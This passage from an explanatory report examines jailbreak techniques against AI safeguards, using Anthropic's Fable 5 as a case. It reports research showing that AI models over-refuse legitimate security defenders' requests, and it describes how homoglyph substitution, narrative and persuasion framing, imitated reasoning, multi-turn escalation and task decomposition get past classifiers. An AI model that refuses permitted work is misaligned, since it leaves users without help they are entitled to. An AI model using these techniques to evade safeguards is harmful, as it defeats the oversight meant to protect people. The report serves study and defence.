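According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order, although safeguards can be strong overall and still have a gap. CAISI's judgement might have carried more weight than that of any party to the dispute, but it reached the public through Anthropic, without the tests or scores behind it. Lutnick's public comment was more general. Center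 for AI Safety's *AISN #76* quotes a post saying that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic took on new obligations at the same time, perhaps in exchange. A letter from Lutnick reportedly records that the company agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, collaborate with the government on future releases and notify it of malicious activity. Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and opened a programme for researchers to report them.

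### The universal claim of 24 July

Three weeks after Fable 5 came back, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak for all major models but did not publish it. As of early December 2026, there is no public record that Pliny has released it, that anyone else has tested it, or that the companies have responded.

The idea is plausible. Anthropic wrote in June that universal jailbreaks would probably turn up eventually, and expert red-teamers had already found some against an earlier version of its classifiers. But Pliny's June screenshots and Amazon's report could not support a claim about every major model. Developers build and train their safeguards separately, so a technique that gets past one company's classifiers may not get past another's.

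Pliny could have meant two things by "universal". One is that the method gets many different models to answer requests they would normally refuse. Anthropic had said in its reply to the June posts that nearly all models share this weakness, and such a method could leave every separate classifier working. The other is that the method unlocks a whole class of dangerous requests on a fully guarded system, which would be a far more serious discovery. The July claim could be true in only the first sense.

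There are good reasons not to publish a working universal jailbreak. Attackers could use it at once, and developers would soon block it, so its finder would lose a valuable secret. Pliny could still demonstrate the method privately by giving it to a developer or an independent evaluator, who could run it on questions Pliny had not seen and report the result without revealing how it worked. That test would be less informative now, because Anthropic has since changed its classifiers and released Fable 5.2, so today's result would not prove whether the method worked in July.

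## Character substitution: what it changes and why filters can miss it

Character substitution works because people recognise letters by their shapes, while a computer stores a number for each character. Two letters can therefore look identical on a screen but have different numbers.

### From letters to tokens

Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, gives every character a number called a code point. The Latin letter a is U+0061, and the Cyrillic letter а, which Russian and many other languages use, is U+0430. The two look the same in most fonts, but they have different code points because they belong to different alphabets.

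Replacing the Latin a in "bank" with the Cyrillic а changes one of the word's four code points. Software usually stores code points as bytes in an encoding called UTF-8, which uses one byte for a basic Latin letter and two for a Cyrillic one. The ordinary word takes four bytes, 62 61 6E 6B in hexadecimal, and the altered word takes five, 62 D0 B0 6E 6B, so a search for the first sequence won't find the second.

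Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with an ID number. The vocabulary contains sequences that were common in a large sample of text, so "bank" is usually a single token. The altered spelling is rare in ordinary writing, so the tokeniser has to build it from smaller pieces, perhaps "b", "а" and "nk". The exact split varies between tokenisers, but the model typically receives several ID numbers, none of which is the one for "bank".

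Other language software also loses the visual resemblance between letters. *Pixel-KWS* (2026), a paper on finding spoken keywords in recordings, avoids this by giving the system pictures of the letters, which stay nearly the same when someone swaps in a look-alike.

### The gap between filter and model

A capable model can usually still read the altered word. Its training text includes many languages, misspellings and damaged files, and the rest of the sentence often leaves only one sensible reading. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) describes an attempt to write exam questions that people could read but chatbots could not. The most popular models often recognised a look-alike character and restored the original, so the researchers had to search for look-alikes that the models failed to identify.

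Character substitution can work as a jailbreak only if the model can read the altered text and the filter can't. If both can read it, the filter blocks the request, and if neither can, the request gets through but the model can't give a useful answer. Filters are commonly worse than the models they protect at reading altered text because they have to check every message with little compute. The model can still refuse a request it deciphers.

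Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, using a heavier disguise than look-alike letters. They put WildGuard, an openly available safety classifier, in front of two open models and rewrote 100 harmful requests as programming or formal-logic exercises. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of the rewritten requests. It blocked 98 when given the plain requests behind the same attacks, so it could classify them once they were readable. The models refused another 34 to 44 of the roughly 70 that got past it, more than the filter had blocked.

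Keyword lists are the kind of filter most vulnerable to character substitution. A simple list blocks a message when a sequence of its stored characters matches an entry, so substituting a single letter breaks the match. Adding the altered spellings to the list soon becomes impractical. A six-letter word with three look-alikes for each letter has four choices per position, or 4⁶ = 4,096 possible spellings.

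A trained classifier doesn't need an exact match. It can use the rest of the sentence, so altering one word removes only part of the evidence. But it processes text as tokens, and many substitutions at once can produce sequences unlike anything in its training data. A classifier that reads the model's answer has an advantage because the model normally answers in ordinary letters, even when the question contains substituted characters. To hide the answer too, an attacker has to get the model to write with substituted characters, which is another step where it can make mistakes.

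### How often altered text gets past filters

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*. They tested six filters, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard, on 78 jailbreak prompts and 476 prompt injections, which are texts that try to make a model follow unintended instructions. They altered the characters in 12 ways and counted a success whenever a filter classed the altered prompt as harmless. Average success on the prompt injections ranged from 88% against the weakest filter to 20% against the most resistant. The most resistant filter was an updated version of a product that had let 77% through.

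These rates measure only the filters. The model might still have refused a prompt that passed, or an output check might have blocked its response. The filters whose size the paper gives have between 86 and 184 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than a frontier model has. Some of the filters were already old when the paper appeared, because the researchers had begun reporting their findings to the vendors in February 2024.

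No 2026 study seems to have repeated the comparison across several safety filters, but newer studies have tested single classifiers. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a test of a detector of AI-written text. Detecting AI-written text is a different task from blocking harmful requests, but it involves the same problem with tokens. The detector caught every unaltered sample. Replacing 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, let 13% of samples through, and replacing 20% let 41% through. Replacing more than that did not let more samples through, so the detector still caught more than half of the most heavily altered texts.

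The effect was smaller in a test by Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*. They built a Polish safety classifier that sorts text into five categories, such as crime and self-harm, and tested it on 520 prompts. Look-alike letters changed 5.5% of its labels. That figure includes changes that made the classifier stricter, so it isn't an evasion rate. The classifier had also seen look-alike letters in training. Repeated letters, which the researchers don't list among the training alterations, changed 14.6% of the labels. This fits the idea that training helps mostly with the disguises it includes, although repeated letters may simply be harder to read.

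A classifier can also catch disguised text that it wasn't trained on. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter built on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It flagged all 100 harmful prompts that the researchers had converted to Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. That doesn't prove the filter recovered the meaning, because a filter that flags anything strange-looking would also catch all 100. Ruling that out would require a matching test on harmless Base64 text. The same filter missed all 60 prompts from another family, which rearranged the structure of a request, until the researchers lowered its threshold from 0.25 to 0.03.

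These results differ too much for any single "character substitution" rate to apply to another system, and none of these studies tested Fable 5. The scoring method can also distort the rates. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) treat encodings and small text alterations as separate mechanisms. They withheld comparative results partly because the automated judges' reliability varied by attack type.

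### Normalisation and look-alike detection

Normalisation, the defence that needs the least computation, converts variant characters to a standard form before the text reaches the filter. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a study of malicious instructions hidden in web pages, found that it added less than 0.5% to processing time. Developers often use a form called NFKC, which merges characters that Unicode defines as versions of the same character. For example, it turns the wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting into ordinary ones and splits the joined "fi" of printed books into two letters.

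Unicode defines the Cyrillic а as a different letter from the Latin a, although they look alike, so NFKC doesn't convert one to the other. A keyword list therefore still misses the altered "bank" after normalisation. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* says this kind of normalisation removes common look-alike tricks, which is true of the wide letters but not of look-alikes from another alphabet.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) sets out a separate procedure for catching those. The software splits accented letters into a base letter and an accent, deletes most invisible characters, and replaces each remaining character with a shared representative for all its lookalikes. It then splits any new accented letters. The result is called a skeleton, and two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. Both spellings of "bank" have the same skeleton, as do the standard's two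 example spellings of "paypal".

Software can also flag a word that mixes alphabets, which would catch the altered "bank" without a list of look-alikes. This check would miss a word written entirely in one foreign alphabet, such as the standard's example of "scope" spelled in Cyrillic letters.

The Unicode Consortium's list of look-alikes covers 6,565 characters, by the blogger paultendo's count in *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*. The Consortium revises the list over time, so a filter's coverage depends on the version its developer installed.

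### The cost to people who use several scripts

The Consortium wrote these checks for names such as web addresses, where an operator can forbid unusual characters. Conversations with an AI model are much less regular. The Russian word for bank, "банк", contains the same Cyrillic а that made the English word suspicious, so a filter that turned every Cyrillic а into a Latin one would misspell ordinary Russian. A filter that flagged every message with mixed alphabets would wrongly flag a programmer's question in Russian about a function with an English name, or a physicist's English sentence containing Greek symbols. Checking each word separately avoids most of these errors but still flags Russian endings attached to Latin abbreviations.

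The Unicode Consortium warns that its tests for look-alikes across scripts are likely to flag many legitimate strings. Deleting invisible characters can also corrupt legitimate text. In Persian, one of them distinguishes a word meaning "a letter" from another meaning "names of", and the usual spelling of "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala needs one to display correctly.

Normalisation can damage text even within one alphabet. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) says that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because it removes distinctions that may carry meaning. For instance, it turns a superscript 9 into an ordinary 9, which changes a formula. Skeletons are even less suitable for reading because they merge the digit 1 with the letter l.

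A developer can normalise a copy of the input for the filter and send the original to the model, which leaves the user's text intact. The defence examined in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) checks each of its 93 text patterns against four versions of the input, including the original and one with look-alikes converted. However, each extra version gives a harmless message another chance to match a pattern, so the filter may wrongly flag it.

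### What happens when the disguise changes

Normalisation works well on the alterations its developer expected. When Górski and colleagues added a step that converted look-alikes back to ordinary letters, the share of labels changed by look-alikes fell from 5.5% to zero. Across all six alterations they tried, the share of changed labels fell from 8.7% to 3.0%. They call the test a partly closed loop because the step reversed changes they had made themselves. The test doesn't show how the classifier would do against an adaptive attacker.

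Output checks have the same weakness if they only match characters. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a check that searched a model's output for a secret string the model was not supposed to leak. When the attack asked for the secret in altered form, the check reduced leaks only from 56.7% to 50.0%. A second version, which decoded the text first, stopped every form the researchers had anticipated, but a form they had held back for testing still succeeded 33% of the time.

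Training a classifier on altered text is more flexible than writing decoding rules, because the classifier may learn to recognise disguises that resemble its examples, while a rule reverses only the alterations it was written for. To find out how far that learning extends, a developer has to test the classifier on disguises left out of the training data. The two methods also work together, with normalisation removing simple alterations before the classifier judges what remains.

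### Was Fable 5's safeguard a keyword filter?

Some accounts of the June claim say Pliny used look-alike letters to get past a keyword filter. BestHub's *How Hackers Cracked Claude Fable 5's Safety Guard* calls the core of the protection a "keyword-based classifier" and says the substitutions made a "static scanner" miss its trigger words. HEAL Security, summarising Pliny's own list of techniques, says the substitutions served "to evade keyword classifiers". If this were right, a few Cyrillic letters could have been enough to defeat the filter.

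The model's early behaviour made the description believable. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that its writer asked "What is protein?" the day after the launch and the system switched to a weaker model. A crude list of biology words would cause that, but so would a trained classifier with a very wide safety margin, which Anthropic says it used. The question got a normal answer by the time the article appeared, which is consistent with both explanations because a developer can edit a list as easily as adjust a classifier's threshold.

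Anthropic's account of its cybersecurity safeguards is hard to reconcile with a word list. The classifiers separate uses that share much of their vocabulary. Anthropic prohibits developing malware but treats taking malware apart to study it and asking about historical vulnerabilities as benign, so a list containing "malware" would block defenders as well as attackers. When Amazon's researchers found a bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier in response. Anthropic is describing its own product, but its published research explains in detail how it builds such systems, and neither BestHub nor HEAL Security offers evidence of a word list.

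Look-alike letters could still have lowered a harm score, as they did for the trained classifiers in the studies above. Fable 5's cyber safeguards have some protection against this because their first stage, the probe, reads the model's own activations. If Fable 5 recognizes an altered word as "bank", its activations should reflect that meaning, and the probe can use them. The technique depends on the filter being weaker than the model, and the probe narrows that gap, though it could still give the request the wrong score.

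## Narrative framing: why context changes what a model will say

Narrative framing changes the apparent reason for a request. Unlike character substitution, which hides the request's words from a filter, it leaves them readable, so there is nothing to decode. The model has to assess whether the stated reason is true and whether it makes the request acceptable.

### Inferring intent from the user's own words

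Whether a request is proper often depends on who is asking and why. A nurse may need to know the lethal dose of a drug to avoid giving it, and a poisoner may ask the same question. A pharmacist who was unsure could check a badge or phone the hospital. A model usually has only the conversation, most of which the user controls, so a dishonest user can copy any explanation an honest one would give.

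In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) twice asked OpenAI's model o3, which had refusal training, for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when it began with what the user wanted to do. Refusal training had taught the model to respond to the intent that the wording implied, and a user can easily change the wording.

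### Forms of framing

Narrative framing places harmful material inside a story. Much of what a story contains is harmless because it is fiction. A villain's threat, for example, is directed only at other characters. But a reader can still follow working instructions that a character recites.

In role-play, the user asks the model itself to become a character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) studied this in three models with public weights (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), recording each model's activations while it played up to 275 characters. The main difference between the characters was roughly how far each lay from the Assistant, the helpful character that post-training teaches. When asked harmful questions alone, the models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. When they were also given a persona chosen to make them comply, they did so 65% to 89%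 of the time.

Distance from the Assistant doesn't explain all of this. "Angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Even so, when the researchers stopped the activations of Qwen and Llama from drifting too far from the Assistant, harmful answers fell by nearly 60% with no loss on four tests of general ability. None of those tests measured fiction writing, which often requires a model to leave its usual voice, so it is unknown whether the limit makes the models less useful to novelists.

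Study framing presents a request as coursework, an exam question or research. Claimed professional authority presents the user as a doctor, a police officer or a security tester. Neither requires a fictional setting, and each is true of many real users. The repair request in Amazon's test of Fable 5 was just as ordinary.

Gradual escalation spreads the framing over several turns. The conversation starts with harmless questions, and each request goes only slightly further than the last. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested it on two versions of Llama-3-8B, one of which had extra training to interrupt harmful output. Earlier work found that this training cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8% on average, but automated escalation succeeded in 54.2% of attempts.

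To find out why, the researchers took five successful conversations and trained small classifiers to tell whether the model's activations looked like those for harmful or benign text. They kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how much of the earlier conversation the model received. When the model received more of the conversation, the classifiers generally labelled less of the answer as harmful. The model apparently came to represent the answer as a normal continuation of a harmless discussion.

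Five conversations with a small model are weak evidence about frontier models. A long history can also count against the user, as it did in Anthropic's influence-campaign test of Mythos 5.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Researchers still rely on two explanations that Wei and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken*. One is called competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and they penalise it for refusing harmless ones. A framing gives the model a respectable reason to help, which can outweigh the tendency to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) lists claims of an educational or research purpose as examples of such framings.

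The other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers a much narrower range of text than general training. A model may therefore understand a request in a form in which it never learned to refuse. This gap is within the model, while look-alike letters exploit a similar gap between a model and its filter.

The explanations lead to different predictions. If the cause is competing objectives, adding a reason to comply should help an attacker even when the request is in plain prose. If the cause is poor generalisation, an unusual form should help even without a reason to comply.

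### The persuasion experiments

The Wharton study *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the social cues that persuade people also affect models. The researchers ran 28,000 conversations asking GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to insult the user or explain how to make a restricted substance. Some prompts used one of seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, and matched control prompts did not. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect persisted in another 98,000 conversations with different insults and substances.

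The team then ran a more demanding study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which all reason before answering. The researchers ran each combination of model, six regulated substances, seven principles and two kinds of prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Overall compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

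| Principle | What it relies on | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Agreement to a smaller request first | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A shared identity | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A respected expert | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Limited time or supply | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | Praise and warmth | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour already done | 24% | 31% |

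The direction of the effect is well supported. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The absolute rates are weaker evidence of how often models help with dangerous requests, because the researchers deliberately chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. Dolan's account also indicates that partial answers counted as compliance.

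Without any persuasion, compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, because each principle had its own control prompt with its own setting and wording. That 38-point spread is more than twice the average effect of persuasion, so ordinary details of context can matter more than a deliberate appeal. The researchers warn against using the results to rank the principles.

Meincke and colleagues think the models learned these responses from human writing, in which people defer to experts and keep their commitments, and from human raters who rewarded cooperative answers. Dolan reports a result that fits this account. Telling a model that a survey of people favoured compliance made it more likely to comply, but citing a survey of AIs had no effect. When the newer models recognised the persuasion, their compliance dropped sharply, so the researchers had to make their cues less obvious.

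A later experiment shows that a persuasion technique can work on one model and backfire on another. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested an old sales method in which a person makes a large request, gets a refusal and then asks for less. The nine models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the 60 main test questions asked for critical opinions about types of institution, not for dangerous instructions. Opus 5 answered the smaller request 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one. The rate fell from 58.8% to 43.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 24.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

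Jordan also tried the method on requests that models had refused in public safety tests. No model became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. The method's success on opinion questions therefore doesn't show that it would get models to give dangerous help.

### Requests in verse

Poems can test whether form alone changes a model's answer, because rewriting a request in verse need not add any reason to grant it. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine developers with 20 handmade poems, which drew unsafe answers 62% of the time on average. The rate was 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 35% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 10% for GPT-5. With only 20 poems, each unsafe answer moves a model's rate by five percentage points.

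The researchers also had a model convert 1,200 standard test prompts into verse, which allowed a direct comparison with prose. Unsafe answers rose from 8% to 43%. The increase varied greatly by developer. The rate rose from 9.9% to 72.0% for DeepSeek's models and from 8.9% to 65.8% for Google's, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose.

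These results support mismatched generalisation, and the low rates at two developers suggest that training can close most of the gap. The results don't rule out competing objectives, since a poem may also make a request seem like a creative exercise. Bisconti and colleagues did not isolate which feature of the verse mattered. Three judge models labelled the answers, and humans checked a sample. The study did not test additional safety layers such as separate filters. "Universal" in its title refers to success across many models and subjects, not to a universal jailbreak of a guarded system.

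Within the GPT-5 family, the smallest model was the most resistant. Of the converted prompts, 1.5% succeeded against GPT-5 nano, 3.7% against GPT-5 mini and 6.1% against GPT-5. A weaker model may fail to identify the request in the poem.

### Who seems to be speaking

A third explanation is that models identify the source of a passage partly by its style. Bullwinkel and colleagues found weak evidence for this when they pasted a whole escalating conversation, including the model's replies, into one user message. The activations for the final answer hardly changed, so it made little difference whether the earlier replies were marked as the model's or the user's.

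*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested the idea with 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. The plain requests and standard jailbreaks had success rates between 0% and 4%. Adding text that imitated each model's private reasoning and argued for compliance raised the success rate above 80% on the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and to between 17% and 52% on the GPT-5 models.

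Two variations suggest that the models responded more to the style of the argument than to its reasoning. When the researchers replaced the plausible arguments with absurd ones, the success rate hardly changed, at 60% compared with 63%. When they kept the argument but had a model rewrite it without the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%, as mentioned earlier.

The researchers also studied the activations of models with public weights. They put identical passages of web text between different role markers and trained a probe to identify the marker from the activations, so the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. On the attacks, the probe gave the imitated reasoning an average probability of 79% of being the model's own, compared with 68% for the genuine reasoning. Rewriting the imitation lowered its score to 29%. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose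 from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest.

This is strong evidence about one kind of attack, but Ye and colleagues tested imitation reasoning, not stories or false credentials, so other kinds of jailbreak may work differently. Claimed authority plausibly works the same way, because in their tests on agents, simply stating that a passage came from the user made models represent it more like a user's words. Role confusion seems less likely to explain why a model continues a story that it correctly attributes to the user.

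The explanations also matter for safeguards that read a model's activations, as Fable 5's probe does. *HARC* (2026) reports that two small open models represent "this is harmful" and "I should refuse" as partly separate signals, and hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is present. If the harm signal persists, a probe could still block an answer the model has agreed to give. Escalation may be harder to catch this way, because the signs of harm faded in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests.

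### When the stated purpose is true

Many requests that come with a story or credential are honest. Students study poisons and propaganda, novelists write about crimes, and people who defend computer networks have to understand attacks. A developer could train models to distrust every story and credential, but those models would distrust these users too.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate requests from defenders, using 2,390 real prompts from a competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, 34.3% of those for malware analysis and 43.8% of those for system hardening, which means closing off ways to attack a computer. These figures include evasive and very general answers as well as outright refusals.

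Explaining the purpose of a request made models more likely to refuse it. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition and 11.6% of the others. Some of that gap could be because people explain themselves more when a request is sensitive. But when the researchers removed the statements of authorisation from the same requests, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks, since attackers also pose as security researchers.

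The models in this test (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) date from 2024, so the rates may not describe current ones. Models still can't accept claims of authority without helping liars, or treat them as suspicious without penalizing honest professionals for telling the truth.

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when an honest user explains a misunderstood request. They simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models, starting from 398 questions that looked harmful but had a benign purpose. For each question, they listed the harmless information the user needed. The models' first answers supplied only 10.5% to 37.6% of it. When the user stated the purpose at the start, the models supplied 25.1% to 72.1%, so they had been withholding information they could give.

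Clarifying the purpose later in the conversation also helped, but it raised harm scores by an amount that varied by model. The researchers scored each conversation by its most harmful reply, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 counts as harmful. For Claude Haiku 4.5, conversations with a clarification supplied 49.9% of the checklist and scored 2.1 for harm, compared with 28.5% and 1.7 when the user only pushed back, rephrased or made small talk. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures were 57.4% and 3.6 with a clarification, and 31.4% and 2.8 without.

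These simulated users were designed to be honest, so the experiment measures how well models respond to a true explanation. It can't show whether models would recognise a false one, which a liar could have written in the same words.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI addressed this problem in GPT-5 with a method called safe-completion training, which bases safety decisions mainly on the content of the answer rather than the user's intent. The model learns to choose among answering fully, giving general information without operational detail, and declining with an explanation and safer alternatives. It should still refuse when a user openly states an intention to cause harm.

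During training, one grading model scores each answer for safety and another scores it for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

Suppose a complete set of dangerous instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and earns a reward of 0. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.1, while a useful overview that scores 0.6 and 1 earns 0.6. The training therefore favours the overview. Putting the request inside a story should make less difference, because the instructions would be just as dangerous there.

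Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged 90% of answers safe from the model with safe-completion training and 87% from the model with refusal training. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied. The safe-completion model's failures also tended to be less serious. On biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, although those two models differ in many other ways.

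Jordan's experiment suggests why the approach can help honest users. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same subject, and the models answered 263 of them every time. An explanation may be enough for a student who wants to understand the subject. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a related method that keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive help.

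Safe-completion training still depends on the model recognising that its answer would be harmful, and framing can interfere with that judgement too. The GPT-5 models that Ye and colleagues jailbroke in 17% to 52% of attempts had this training. OpenAI's main tests used prompts from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so they give little evidence of how well the training resists an adaptive attacker. The reward can also be higher for a borderline answer than for a safe one. An answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety gets 0.7, more than the safe overview in the example above. An answer that is harmless by itself can also complete a dangerous task when the user combines it with others.

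The method also doesn't give every honest user what they need. A defender testing whether a flaw is exploitable needs the operational detail that a safe completion leaves out, but that detail would be equally useful to an attacker, so judging the output can't distinguish the two. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program instead checks who the user is before the conversation starts, which gives the system information that a user can't supply just by typing it.

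## Multi-agent prompting: splitting and refining requests with other models

Multi-agent prompting uses other model instances in an attack, in any of three ways. A helper model can reword a request each time the target refuses it. Several instances can each ask for a small part of a task, so that every part looks harmless. Or a weaker, less guarded model can do the parts that the target declines. An attacker can combine all three methods, and Pliny's screenshots from June don't show which ones were used.

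### Rewriting a request after each refusal

The helper model receives the attacker's goal and the target's latest reply, then writes the next message. It repeats this until the target complies or the attacker gives up. The attack is therefore adaptive without a person having to reword each message.

Within one conversation, the target model can take its earlier refusals into account, but an attacker can prevent this by opening a new conversation for each attempt. An input classifier then scores only the newest version, with no record of the similar requests that just failed. Rewording helps less against an output classifier, because a dangerous answer is equally dangerous however many attempts it took. The attempts do leave a series of similar, mostly refused requests, but a check on single messages can't detect that pattern.

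Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, tested whether a model could run such an attack unsupervised. They instructed four reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate text before answering, to jailbreak nine other models in ten-turn conversations. The attacking models tried to get answers to 70 harmful requests. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5. According to the 2025 preprint, only detailed guidance that a layperson could follow earned a 5.

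The study's best-known figure, a 97.14% success rate, means that 68 of the 70 requests drew the top score of 5 at least once across the 36 pairings of attacker and target, not that an attack on a particular model works that often. With all four attackers counted together, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86% (two of the 70). Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got a top score from at least one target on 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on 13%, largely because it kept revealing its tactics to the targets.

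When the researchers sent the same requests directly, no target gave top-scoring answers to more than 4.3% of them, so the conversations clearly made a difference. With an attacker that had no reasoning training, four of 900 replies (0.4%) received top scores. The comparable share in the main experiment ranged from 2.3% of replies on drugs to 7.9% on cybercrime. Reasoning ability therefore seems to help an attacker a good deal, but far less than comparing 0.4% with 97% would suggest.

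The study tested target models from 2024 and 2025 without a separate classifier in front of them. The researchers tried one simple defence, attaching a fixed reminder to every incoming message that told the target to refuse if the conversation had been escalating towards harm. With this reminder in place and DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only five of 900 messages drew a top score. The researchers did not determine how many harmless conversations the reminder would disrupt.

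Developers use the same method to harden their models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained against a varied set of defending models and then used in training GPT-5.6. The paper deals mainly with prompt injection, but one of its experiments helps explain why refinement works. Given the same number of queries, an attacker that read each result before trying again succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts.

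### Dividing a task into harmless parts

Someone planning a surprise party orders a cake from a baker, books the back room of a restaurant, has a printer make thirty cards and hires a musician for Friday evening. Each supplier knows one detail. The baker sells cakes every day and couldn't tell from the order that it was for a surprise, or whom it was for. Only the planner knows the whole plan, though someone who read the planner's credit card statement might guess it.

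Decomposition works the same way. A person or a coordinating model splits the task, separate instances each put one part to the target, and the coordinator assembles the answers. If each part goes into a new conversation, the target has no record of the others. The input classifier receives an ordinary question and the output classifier an ordinary answer. Even an exchange classifier, which reads the two together, receives only one part of the task. A better classifier could detect a disguised request, but here each safeguard may already be classifying its part correctly.

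*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a test of 253 harmful tasks, which the researchers split into six parts on average. They gave each part by itself to three openly available safety classifiers, which labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of the parts benign. The researchers ran this test to confirm that the parts were harmless on their own, so the results are better evidence of how well the splitting worked than of how good the classifiers were.

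Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tried decomposition on nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They split two harmful projects into steps and gave each step an innocent explanation. An attempt counted as a success if the collected answers earned at least half the points on a list of components. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded when all the steps came in one prompt, 26% when the same steps came one after another in a conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a fresh session. The more the steps were separated, the smaller the share of failures that came from refusals, and the larger the share that came from sessions lacking something an earlier step should have supplied.

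Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Spreading out the steps made little difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol supplied none of the harmful components in either project, however the steps were presented. The study shows that the technique works on some recent models, but two projects and 20 runs per combination are too few to rank them. Isak and Dressman also accessed all nine models through GitHub Copilot, whose own filters may have affected the results.

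### Giving the declined part to a weaker model

An attacker can split a harmful task between two models, sending the difficult but harmless part to a frontier model and the easy but harmful part to a small model with public weights. The frontier model would refuse the harmful part. The small model is less capable, but the attacker can run it privately and train away its refusals. Because the frontier developer's safeguards never receive the harmful part, even perfect refusals and classifiers would not stop this.

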